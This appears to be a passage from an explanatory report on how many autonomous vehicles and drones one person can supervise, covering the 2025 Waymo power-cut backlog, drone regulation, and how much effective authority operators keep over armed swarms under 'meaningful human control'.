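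A storm, power cut or airspace closure gives many vehicles the same problem at once. The simple queue described earlier doesn't account for this because it assumes that vehicles run into trouble independently, in which case 40 simultaneous requests would almost never happen. Extra staff shorten the wait during a surge but have very little to do on an ordinary day.

| Operators | Vehicles each | Wait for the last vehicle | Utilisation on an ordinary day |
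|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 19 min 30 s | 33% |
| 2 | 20 | 9 min 30 s | 17% |
| 4 | 10 | 4 min 30 s | 8% |
| 8 | 5 | 2 min | 4% |
| 14 | Up to 3 | 1 min | 2% |

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote employee a request to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests for confirmation spiked and formed a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion.

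In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo reported that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The average car therefore crossed about eight dark signals. Waymo also reported that a car with a question waits until someone answers. Each signal could prompt another question, so a car that had just received an answer could rejoin the queue at the next junction. The Voice of San Francisco reports that requests built up toward evening and increasingly overloaded the system.

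The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That figure probably counts stops rather than cars, since only 829 cars were in the area during the peak. If so, the robotaxis made roughly one long stop for every five dark traffic signals they crossed. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the power cut.

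The same event also overloaded Waymo's hotline for emergency services. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo eventually paused its ride service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

Two months later, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 remote agents are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that Waymo employs 70 agents, but 70 is the number on duty, so the workforce must be larger. Waymo's figures give about 43 cars per agent on duty, but the 3,000 cars are the whole fleet, including any that are parked or charging. Waymo declined to give the ratio of agents to cars in operation at a city hearing in March 2026.

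Nobody outside the company can calculate the agents' utilisation either, because that requires knowing how many requests they receive. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters to seven companies that run self-driving vehicles, found that all seven refused to say how often remote staff step in.

As a rough calculation, suppose all 829 cars had requested help at once, all 70 agents had handled only those requests, and each answer had taken 30 seconds. Each agent would have had up to 12 requests, and the last car would have waited five and a half minutes for an agent. During that time, no agent would have been available to help cars in Waymo's other cities.

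Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests. In a regional power cut it can now send instructions to the whole fleet, so that cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", a company manager said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Waymo also told the hearing that it had trained its hotline staff further, started ranking problems by urgency and improved its staffing for major incidents, but it couldn't say how many people it had added.

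An instruction about dark traffic signals does not help when cars get stuck for other reasons. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks show and blocked it for hours, KQED reported.

### Remote advice and remote driving

A remote driver steers and brakes one car at a time over a video link. A remote adviser answers questions, such as whether a junction is clear or which way to go round an obstacle, while the car's software drives.

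In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo says that its agents only give advice and don't watch particular cars. When a car sends a request, an available agent with the right certification answers it and then returns to a shared pool. Answers arrive within seconds on average, and in the vast majority of cases the car has already resolved the question by itself. The car's software can also reject the advice.

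Link delays matter much less for advising a car than for steering it. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for its staff in the Philippines. A car going 30 miles per hour travels more than three metres in 250 milliseconds. That delay is a serious handicap for someone steering the car, but it hardly affects someone answering a question about a stopped car.

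Some companies use both advice and remote driving. Tesla told Markey's office that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, though by February 2026 nobody had used it outside training. The difference between the methods matters most in a surge. One person helping ten stalled cars in turn reaches the last after four and a half minutes if each needs 30 seconds of advice, but after 45 minutes if each needs five minutes of remote driving. A ratio based on advice therefore doesn't apply when staff have to drive.

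Advice can also do harm. Markey's report cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an agent gave it incorrect information. The software can reject advice, but that didn't prevent the mistake. Agents working through a backlog also have less time to check their answers.

### Spare capacity and shared pools

The more spare time an operator has, the faster they can clear a backlog. If routine work keeps arriving and takes up a share *u* of the operator's time, a backlog of *B* minutes takes *B*/(1 − *u*) minutes to clear. The 20-minute backlog from the 40 vehicles takes 40 minutes at 50 per cent utilisation, 67 minutes at 70 per cent and 200 minutes at 90 per cent.

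In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo argue that spare time is useful even without a surge. They had 48 people search simulated buildings for bombs, some alone and some in pairs. A harder version added mine clearing and gave participants 14 robots to direct. Each person in a pair ran more than 35 per cent fewer robots than people working alone. In the harder version, people in pairs also reported less time pressure and answered 42 per cent more questions from a simulated commander.

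However, the second person added little to the main task. Pairs found an average of 30.5 mines, compared with 28 for one person. The difference was small because the remaining mines were scattered and hard to find. The second person helped mainly with answering the commander's questions.

Whetten and colleagues then built a computer model in which operators used spare time to give robots extra attention. Total performance was highest when operators kept half their capacity free. But the model's settings made extra attention unusually valuable. Robots run by a fully loaded operator never got above a tenth of their best possible performance, so even a little more help improved them a lot. The researchers warn that the 50 per cent figure depends on their assumptions. Operators can drop the extra attention in a surge, but the robots will then perform worse just when conditions are bad.

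Sharing vehicles among operators makes better use of the same spare time. Researchers call this m:N, meaning *m* people for *N* vehicles. Suppose ten operators look after 40 vehicles each, and a local power cut affects all 40 of one operator's vehicles. If only that operator can help, the last vehicle waits 19.5 minutes. If all ten share the work, each takes four vehicles and the last waits 90 seconds. But if the power cut affects all 400 vehicles, every operator has 40 requests and sharing doesn't help. A pool that covers several cities therefore protects against local events better than a pool of the same size in one city.

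The size of the pool also depends on how operators share work. In a call-centre arrangement like Waymo's, each request goes to any free operator, who may know nothing about that vehicle's situation. Alternatively, each operator can have their own vehicles and hand some over when busy. If a handover takes 20 seconds of both people's time and the job itself takes 30, the busy operator saves only 10 seconds and the colleague spends 50.

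In *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*, Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson tried to predict when an operator might need such help. Each pilot supervised 12 simulated delivery drones, and sudden airspace closures forced two or four of them to change route at the same time. A model based on the pilots' actions correctly classified workload ratings as above or below the median 64 to 76 per cent of the time, when guessing would be right about half the time. That is too unreliable to trigger handovers automatically. The model also used the time a pilot took to send the first new route, so it could make a prediction only after the pilot had started responding. The data came from ten pilots, who gave their orders aloud to a researcher because of pandemic restrictions.

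A NASA-sponsored working group first looked for the smallest number of people who could safely oversee a given number of aircraft. By its July 2025 meeting, it had concluded that the ideal ratio depends on factors besides the number of aircraft, including the surrounding traffic, the size of the area and the person's role. Research discussed there found that communication requirements affected workload and performance more than the number of drones did, according to Unmanned Airspace's *How many drones/pilotless eVTOLs can a single operator manage?*. The group, now called Routine Autonomous Multi-Aircraft Operations, scheduled a meeting for March 2026 to develop white papers. Its subgroups' topics include handovers, crew roles and ways to test whether an operation is safe.

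### Teams and specialists

Porat and colleagues compared lone operators with teams and concluded that one person has the advantage when camera views overlap and a team does when they don't. The first conclusion is too simple, because the teams of three that watched one building were slower to settle in but missed fewer vehicles. Porat and colleagues didn't test the second directly, because no team tried the three separate tasks that most lone operators had failed.

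One suggested ratio for everyday work is one operator for every two aircraft, rising to three on demand. This builds some surge capacity into normal staffing. With 12 aircraft, two of the six operators could be called away to an emergency and the other four could still cover the fleet, at three aircraft each.

Another of their experiments shows what specialists can add. Experienced operators sent a slow ground vehicle along a border fence and watched for obstacles in its path and hazards on the fence, with about 100 events an hour.

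| Arrangement | Time to spot an obstacle | Obstacles missed | Time to spot a fence hazard | Fence hazards missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One driver and one observer, one vehicle | 4 s | 3% | 3 s | 2% |
| One person doing both jobs, one vehicle | 7 s | 6% | 9 s | 5% |
| One observer, five vehicles | 5 s | 4% | 4.5 s | 3% |

One person who only watched five vehicles did better than one person who both drove and watched a single vehicle. The five vehicles still need drivers, so with one driver each the crew would be six people, compared with ten if every vehicle had its own driver and observer. Only three people took part in the second and third arrangements. Even the driver-observer pairs were sometimes slow to stop the vehicle after the observer saw a hazard.

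Whetten and colleagues also found that pairs cleared more mines when one partner concentrated on the mine-clearing robots, with a correlation of 0.89. They found no such link for bombs. The pairs chose their own roles, so the better pairs may have been better at dividing the work.

When only specialists can handle a problem, fewer agents are available for it. At Waymo, a US-based Event Response Team deals with collisions, police and towing. Suppose 15 of the 70 agents on duty belonged to that team. In a surge, all 70 might be able to answer requests about dark traffic signals, but only those 15 could deal with cars blocking ambulances. Training more agents for these urgent jobs would help, even if the total number on duty stayed the same.

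### Safe defaults and fleet limits

A vehicle that can wait safely needs less help in a surge. A drone might land at a prepared site, and a car might park at the kerb. A car that stops in a junction keeps its passengers fairly safe but blocks other traffic.

Stopped cars can also get in one another's way. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, pointed out that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking other robotaxis, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. Remote assistance that treats each car as a separate problem can't easily do that. Staff who answer requests in order of arrival could spend their time on cars that are boxed in while the car blocking them waits.

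Letting cars proceed without an operator's approval eliminates the queue of requests, but it also means no operator checks each case. Operators therefore need a quick way to cancel a fleet-wide instruction that turns out to be wrong, and someone has to watch the first few cars that follow it.

A company can also limit how many vehicles it puts in one area. The limit follows from the longest acceptable wait:

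vehicles = operators available × (longest acceptable wait/time per request + 1).

If vehicles can wait up to two minutes and each request takes 30 seconds, one operator can cover five vehicles, so 20 available operators allow 100 vehicles in the area. The formula counts only one request per vehicle, so the limit would have to be lower in San Francisco, where cars could send another request at the next junction.

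### Aviation rules in December 2026

In the United States, Part 107, the standard rule for small drones, lets each pilot fly only one at a time. Anyone who wants to fly more needs a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and has to show that the operation will be safe under the waiver's conditions.

Drone-delivery companies can also fly as certificated air carriers. FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) counts seven such carriers. The FAA approves these operations company by company, so a ratio it allows one carrier doesn't automatically apply to another with different aircraft, software or procedures. The Wing study's figure of 76 drones per pilot comes from simulation research and doesn't give anyone permission to fly that many.

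The proposed Part 108 rule would let qualified companies fly drones beyond the operator's sight without a waiver for each case, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. Companies would have to develop training programmes, keep detailed records and make sure that staff are qualified and fit for duty, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025). Larger fleets could fly under a certificate that requires further safety procedures and training, according to Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight* (2025).

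The FAA proposed its Part 108 rule in August 2025 and reopened part of it for comment in January 2026. On 3 December 2026, four days before the legal deadline, the final version was still with the White House office that reviews regulations, where it had been since July, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. Ryan also cites a government audit that found gaps in the FAA's planning for communications and for avoiding collisions between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Until the rule takes effect, companies depend on waivers and individual approvals.

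European rules sort drone flights by risk. For flights outside the lowest-risk category, including most flights beyond the pilot's sight, a company usually assesses the risks, proposes ways to reduce them and applies to its national aviation authority. The authority can judge the number of drones per pilot together with the aircraft, the area and the emergency procedures. This allows a higher ratio over empty farmland than over a city, but applicants can't look up the acceptable number in advance.

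### Fixed ratios and surge tests

According to Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three robotaxis, though they have since loosened the rule. A fixed ratio is easy to inspect and limits how long a car can wait for help. If all three cars need help at once and each request takes 30 seconds, the third waits one minute. At 43 cars per agent, the last would wait 21 minutes. But a fixed ratio keeps staff idle when the software improves, and it sets the same limit for a well-trained agent with good tools as for a poor one.

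California regulates response time instead, and leaves the number of staff to the company. A state law required robotaxi companies, by July 2026, to run a phone line on which emergency services can reach a person within 30 seconds. During the power cut, one dispatcher waited more than 50 minutes. The law does not cover requests from stranded cars.

Missy Cummings, whose research added waiting to the fan-out formula, and the safety engineer Philip Koopman want companies to need extra permits once a fleet passes a certain size. Companies would have to show that they can handle large-scale failures, as reported in *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025). For now, US robotaxi companies have no federal standards for remote assistance. Waymo commissioned an outside audit of its remote assistance programme in 2025. The company's description of the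 audit covers training, daily operations and cybersecurity, but doesn't mention a test of how the programme would handle a citywide surge.

A subgroup of the NASA group is developing simulations that drone companies could run thousands of times before they apply for certification. If those simulations give each drone its own random faults, they could run for years without producing anything like the San Francisco power cut. The company has to deliberately simulate such an event at the busiest hour, with the usual number of staff on duty, and then report how long the last vehicle waited.

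## Working out how much authority the person still holds

An army or a company can put one person in charge of 60 drones by writing it into a procedure. That gives the person formal authority, meaning the right to decide. To have effective authority, the person also needs enough time and information to judge a decision, and a way to change the outcome before it is too late.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) draws the same distinction for companies, using "real authority" to mean effective control over decisions. A boss may have the right to overrule a subordinate, but a boss who knows little about the options does best to approve whatever the subordinate suggests, because a blind choice would probably be worse. In practice, the subordinate then makes the decision. Overload, urgent decisions and a wide span of control all shift real authority to subordinates,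 and someone supervising a large fleet may face all three at once.

### Who makes each decision as the group grows

The table lists the main decisions in an armed drone mission, assuming that the operator supervises four drones individually and approves their proposals, directs 20 with plays, and starts a prepared mission plan for 100.

| Decision | 4 drones, individual approval | 20 drones, plays | 100 drones, mission plan |
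|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Commander | Commander | Commander |
| Limits on area, time and targets | Commander | Commander, plus the designers of the play | Commander and planners, before launch |
| Which drone does what | Operator | Software, unless the operator names particular drones | Software |
| Routes | Software proposes, operator approves | Software | Software |
| Replanning | Software proposes, operator approves | Software, though the operator can cancel the play | Software, though the operator can recall a group |
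| Identifying targets | Operator, from video | Software proposes, operator confirms | Software proposes, people confirm as many as they have time for |
| Using force | Operator | Operator, if there is time to approve each strike | Several people if each strike needs approval, otherwise software |

People still set the goals, whatever the size of the fleet. They hand over task allocation, route planning and replanning first, because these require the most decisions. Whether a person still decides when to use force in a fleet of 100 drones depends on the rules and on how many people are on duty.

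Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) divide the work similarly in *Swarm Robotics*, a report for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Before launch, people set the objectives and conditions, study possible targets and choose the weapons. After launch, they write, the swarm arguably exercises tactical control, the military term for directing movements locally and in detail.

The form of the order also affects who decides. An operator might tell a swarm to go to an area, look for red things and form a protective boundary around them. Programmers must already have defined "red thing" and "protective boundary", so they made part of the decision months earlier. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli say that an operator who picks from a library of programmed behaviours is like a switch. A broad order such as "secure the perimeter" gives the operator more freedom to say what they want, but leaves the robots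 to interpret it.

Sometimes the person decides only where and when the drones may operate. When the US Air Force tested a swarm of 103 small drones released from military aircraft, planners asked for a flight plan for each one. The drones worked out their own paths in the air, so the planners had to learn to plan for a "box" of airspace instead.

Other people can narrow the operator's choices too. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli give the example of an analyst who proposes one target and leaves out others, which limits the commander's options. Software that ranks targets has the same effect. In OFFSET, the person in the headset mostly started plans that the team had written before the shift.

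Civil fleets involve no decisions about force, but their other decisions shift in the same way. A delivery pilot supervising 76 drones plans none of their routes but can pause all departures, which is a large and effective power. A Waymo agent has limited authority because the car's software can reject the agent's advice.

### How much one person can review

Suppose each drone makes two consequential choices a minute, such as taking a different street or leaving one building to look at another, and a person needs 15 seconds to review each choice. One person can then review four choices a minute. Four drones make eight, so the person can review half of them. Sixty drones make 120, so the person can review about 3 per cent.

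Suppose the software makes those choices alone and people approve only the targets. If each of the 60 drones proposes one target every ten minutes, six proposals arrive every minute. If each review takes 30 seconds, that is three minutes of work every minute, enough to keep three people constantly busy.

| Drones | Share of all choices one person can review | People needed to review every choice | Targets proposed per minute | People needed to approve targets, without pause | People needed at up to 70% utilisation |
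|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 20 | 10% | 10 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 60 | 3% | 30 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 100 | 2% | 50 | 10 | 5 | 8 |

If people decide only on targets, 60 drones need three staff instead of 30, or five under the usual 70 per cent guideline. These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that each review takes 30 seconds. If judging a target properly takes two minutes, 60 drones need 12 people working without pause, while an employer who assumes ten seconds needs only one person on paper. Anyone who claims that people approve every target should therefore state how long a review takes and what the reviewer checks.

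Six targets arrive each minute. With one reviewer instead of three, only two get a decision in that time, so the queue grows by four. After ten minutes 40 targets are waiting, and the last won't get a decision for another 20 minutes. The reviewer can still prevent any strike by not approving it. But commanders who want the strikes will press for faster answers, and to keep up, the reviewer would have to decide on each target in ten seconds.

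The percentages in the table also give every choice equal weight. Someone who reviews the right 3 per cent could control most of what matters. But they would have to know which choices matter before reviewing them, and at 120 choices a minute, software will probably have to pick them out.

A small share doesn't necessarily lead to bad results. In a simplified version of Aghion and Tirole's model, the superior knows enough to make the best choice with probability *E* and otherwise accepts the subordinate's suggestion, which is worth a fraction *α* of the best choice. The average result, as a share of the best possible, is

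*E* + (1 − *E*)*α*.

Suppose the software's choices are worth 95 per cent of the best ones and a review always finds the best one. Reviewing half of the choices then gives 97.5 per cent of the best possible result, and reviewing 3 per cent gives about 95 per cent. Many organisations would accept that difference to save on staff. But if the software misreads the commander's intent and its choices are worth only half as much as the best ones, reviewing half of them gives 75 per cent and reviewing 3 per cent gives about 52 per cent. A fleet can therefore perform well for months after its operator has lost nearly all control, and its results show the loss only when the software makes poor choices.

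Aghion and Tirole also conclude that companies benefit when top managers are somewhat overloaded, because subordinates who expect less interference put more effort into finding good projects. Less checking has no such effect on software, so overloading a drone fleet's supervisor has the drawbacks without that benefit.

### Whether setting goals and limits is enough

Paul Scharre's essay *Commanding the Swarm* (CNAS, 2015) describes a future in which people command at the mission level and vehicles handle more of the rest. On this view, someone who sets the goals and limits is in command, even if they never see most of the decisions that follow.

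*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) discusses a legal version of this argument by Mark Roorda. Roorda holds that commanders who properly follow NATO's targeting procedures will use autonomous weapons only where the weapons can behave as intended. If a commander uses them elsewhere, the commander is clearly responsible for the results. On this view, nobody has to take part at the moment of attack. Peter Asaro, who has argued for a ban on autonomous weapons, holds that a person must decide to start each attack, close to the time it happens. The 60 drones in the example need at least three people throughout the mission under Asaro's rule, and none after launch under Roorda's.

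Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can be in control without being close to the attack in time or space, but they doubt that following the procedure is enough. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to weigh before using such a weapon. The list includes whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether staff could switch it off immediately, whether the enemy could take it over, and how well its operators are trained. A general can sign off on the procedure without being able to answer any of these questions.

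They are equally critical of approval without time to judge. A person can be "in the loop" but have too little information or too few options to influence what happens, as when the job is to press a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. Quick approval can still have some value, since even a rushed reviewer can catch a glaring mistake, and tests with planted errors could show how many mistakes reviewers catch. Using the record of approvals to assign responsibility is a weaker justification. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so blaming someone who had ten seconds may be unfair and hard to defend in court.

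Others ask which decisions people have kept. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote the International Committee of the Red Cross's conclusion that states appear to agree broadly on keeping human control over weapons' "critical functions", which in these debates usually means selecting and attacking targets. By this standard, software could choose routes and allocate drones as long as people still chose what to attack.

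Ekelhof and Persi Paoli reply that a focus on selecting and attacking targets is too limited, because people at many levels influence an attack long before anyone fires. The staffing figures are a strong argument for reserving only a few decisions for people, since almost nobody would have enough staff to review every decision. But Ekelhof and Persi Paoli's objection still applies to whatever happens before the review. If software sends every drone to the same district, a person who carefully approves each target there won't learn what the drones would have found in the next district.

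### Meaningful human control

Diplomats and campaigners often ask for "meaningful human control" over weapons without defining it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for it, which they call tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them. One way to test this is to ask what the system would do if the facts were different. For example, if there were children near the target, would it detect them and act as the responsible people would want? Good past results aren't enough to show that it would. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that told wolves from huskies correctly because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a drone that had learned to recognise rocket launchers by the forest tracks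 they park on could mistake a timber lorry for a launcher.

Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the programmers know the software's weaknesses but think the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the software. Nobody then meets both parts of the condition, even though a person was assigned to every step.

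Neither condition requires the person at the console to be in control. The relevant reasons can be those of designers or lawmakers, and the person who understands the system can be someone else in the chain. A swarm of 100 drones could therefore be under meaningful human control in this sense while its operator had almost no effective authority. Meeting the conditions also doesn't make an attack right, because a commander could deliberately use such a swarm to attack unlawfully.

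The account is more useful for working out who should answer for an operator's failure. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot who becomes "locked in" to an automated system that leaves no way to avoid a collision. The pilot may be to blame for not checking the system beforehand, but its designers or inspectors may also be responsible. An operator with ten seconds to judge each target is in a similar position, so whoever chose the ratio of operators to drones would bear much of the responsibility for a mistaken approval.

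### How far a swarm resembles soldiers under an officer

People who think setting goals and limits counts as real command often compare the operator to an officer. Officers don't approve every shot, and many armies encourage them to leave the details to subordinates. Indian doctrine, which Ekelhof and Persi Paoli quote, calls for centralised intent and decentralised execution. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, proposes commander's intent as a model for drones that lose contact with their operators, because soldiers who are cut off can use it to set themselves new tasks that serve the original goal.

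The comparison works well for routes and the division of tasks. It is less convincing for decisions about force, because an officer relies on soldiers to do things that software can't do, or can't yet do reliably.

A soldier told to take a hill usually knows why it matters, and can report that the enemy has left and there is no longer any reason to take it. In *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control*, Bunker (2020) asked how far armed robots could work within mission command, the US Army's approach to command, which depends on subordinates making decisions. In the same year, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli reported that it was unreasonable to expect robots to carry out an order like "take that hill". Language models have since made it much easier to turn such an order into a plan, but in the disaster-rescue simulations described earlier, far more missions succeeded when a person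 checked the plan.

Soldiers can also question an order that makes no sense, and they have a duty to refuse one that is clearly unlawful. Software can block actions that break a rule, but only if someone thought of the rule beforehand. Soldiers also differ from one another, which gives an officer some protection against mistakes. Suppose an order rests on an outdated map, and three platoon leaders each have an independent 50 per cent chance of noticing. At least one will notice 87.5 per cent of the time. A hundred drones with identical software and the same map will probably all detect the error or all miss it.

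Finally, a court can try a soldier who kills a prisoner, but it can't try a program. Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?*, an article on drone swarms in Ukraine, cites the researcher Vincent Boulanin's view that the law binds a commander who uses a swarm exactly as it binds one who orders an artillery strike. On that view, a swarm is legally closer to artillery than to a platoon, even though a swarm, unlike an artillery shell, can change targets after launch. The commander therefore hands over the kind of decisions an officer gives to soldiers, but the swarm can't share responsibility for them.

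### What governments have promised

The US Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, reissued in January 2023, requires designers to make sure that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. A 2018 government paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, calls "appropriate" a flexible term, with no single level that fits every situation. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the new directive for repeating the phrase from the 2012 version without clarifying it.

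The phrase sets no minimum time for a review and no maximum number of drones. There are good reasons for this flexibility, since shooting down incoming missiles leaves less time for judgement than a planned attack on a bridge. But the phrase also concerns how a system is designed, so a unit could assign 60 drones to one operator even if the system let that operator study each target for as long as they liked.

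Two other requirements could fill part of this gap. The US Department of Defense requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. It also requires the weapons to have performed well under realistic conditions. If evaluators tested the weapons with the real number of operators and at the real pace of a mission, they could measure how often a person changed a wrong decision in time.

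The directive doesn't apply to unarmed vehicles. It could therefore leave out a reconnaissance swarm that selects which buildings to photograph, even if commanders use the photographs to choose targets for other weapons.

The United States and China have made a broader statement, but its meaning is even less clear. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed people should always take part in military decisions made by AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" and said the agreement meant no major operation should begin without a human involved.

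China's published account, by contrast, doesn't mention military decisions. It reports Xi's call for the two countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

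One person who pressed a button to launch 100 armed drones would satisfy Bessent's description of how an operation should begin. The description leaves open who would choose the targets over the next 20 minutes and whether a strike by a single drone would count as "major". His statement about "any military decisions" is much stricter. If it covered every choice in the earlier example, 50 people would have to review the decisions of 100 drones.

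### What the person could notice and stop

An operator who can't review every decision might still be able to stop the mission when something goes wrong. To do that, they have to notice the problem, understand it and get a command through before it causes harm.

Noticing alone can take several minutes, as it did in the Wing and strike-drone experiments. The 60 drones in the example make 240 choices in two minutes and 600 in five. If they can attack without approval, they also attack 12 targets in two minutes and 30 in five.

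Suppose the operator needs two minutes to notice a problem and 30 seconds to understand it, and a stop command takes another 30 seconds to work. In a 20-minute survey of a town, they could stop the drones with most of the work still to do and send them out again, so the stop button gives them effective authority. In an attack where the drones reach their targets 90 seconds after launch, the same button gives them none, because the attack is over before they notice a problem.

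Aghion and Tirole describe a similar arrangement in companies, which they call contingent delegation. A subordinate starts a project without asking, and the superior can stop it later, but will do so only if the mistake costs more than stopping the project. This arrangement suits a drone on a bad route, because turning it round uses a few minutes of battery, but not a strike, which nobody can undo.

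The operator's chances of noticing also depend on how the software departs from the commander's intent. If a drone leaves its permitted area, a simple program can detect that and sound an alarm. But suppose a swarm ordered to secure a perimeter guards the wrong side of the building. Every drone stays within its limits and looks busy on the screen. To notice the mistake, the operator has to know how the software interpreted the order.

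Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe conveying intent between a swarm and its supervisors, in either direction, as particularly challenging. They found no general method for predicting a group's behaviour from the rules that each robot follows. Robots that choose from a library of programmed behaviours are more predictable than those that work out their own response to a broadcast order, but they cope less well with situations the programmers didn't foresee. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2019) went further, arguing that people face real limits in controlling swarms because the robots act as a collective. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli accept that nobody can direct every robot, but they don't think a loss of human control is inevitable.

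A commander could more easily notice when the drones depart from the commander's intent if the software stated how it interpreted the order before launch. For the perimeter, it might list which sides it will guard, how many drones each side will get and what would make it change the plan. The commander could correct the list, and a separate program could sound an alarm if the drones departed from it. The program wouldn't catch mistakes the list doesn't cover, but the list would turn part of the commander's intent into limits a machine can check.

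None of this helps when jamming cuts the link. The operator can no longer see what the drones are doing or stop them, so the only human control left is the instructions given before launch. Whether the drones should carry on, wait or come home after losing contact is therefore one of the most important decisions for a person to keep. It is also one of the easiest to keep, because the commander can make it before launch without time pressure.

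### Alternatives to handing over more decisions

Commanders and companies can also change the operation to fit the people they have. The example of the 60 drones that propose six targets a minute shows what they would give up with each option.

Five operators could approve all the targets with some time to spare. Adding people to check the same decision is less reliable, because each may leave the checking to the others. Aghion and Tirole describe this free riding among superiors who share the benefits of supervising one subordinate. It would usually be better to give each reviewer different targets and have someone else look for patterns across all of them. Without that person, five careful reviewers could each approve reasonable targets and not notice that the drones had ignored half the town.

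One person could review all the targets at 70 per cent utilisation if each drone proposed one every 43 minutes instead of every ten. A mapping company might accept that delay, but an army under attack probably couldn't. Saxon warns that the military advantage of speed may influence how much human judgement commanders consider acceptable. An army that plans to slow down whenever reviewers fall behind should therefore practise doing so under pressure, or it may abandon the plan in battle.

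**Smaller groups.** At the original pace, one person can review the targets of 14 drones while being busy 70 per cent of the time. Covering 60 drones this way takes five people, the same number as a shared pool. Each reviewer would know their own area better and might notice sooner when the drones departed from the plan, though a pool would cope better with a sudden rush in one area. Smaller groups may be less able to overwhelm an enemy's defences, but Ekelhof and Persi Paoli point out that the best size depends on the mission, and that large swarms attract attention and are harder to coordinate.

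A commander can also narrow the drones' task so that they make fewer consequential choices. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of driverless cars, which would never have to deal with cyclists or pedestrians if they had their own lanes. A commander could similarly restrict armed drones to one type of target in an area without civilians. If this cut the proposals from six a minute to one, a single reviewer would be busy only half the time. The drones would ignore anything outside those limits, including some real threats.

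Narrowing the task looks like the best place to start, because it needs no extra staff and leaves more time for each remaining decision. Its main weakness is that the limits can go out of date, for instance if families return to an area that was empty when the commander approved it. The permission to attack could therefore expire after 20 minutes, so that the drones have to stop until someone rechecks the area.
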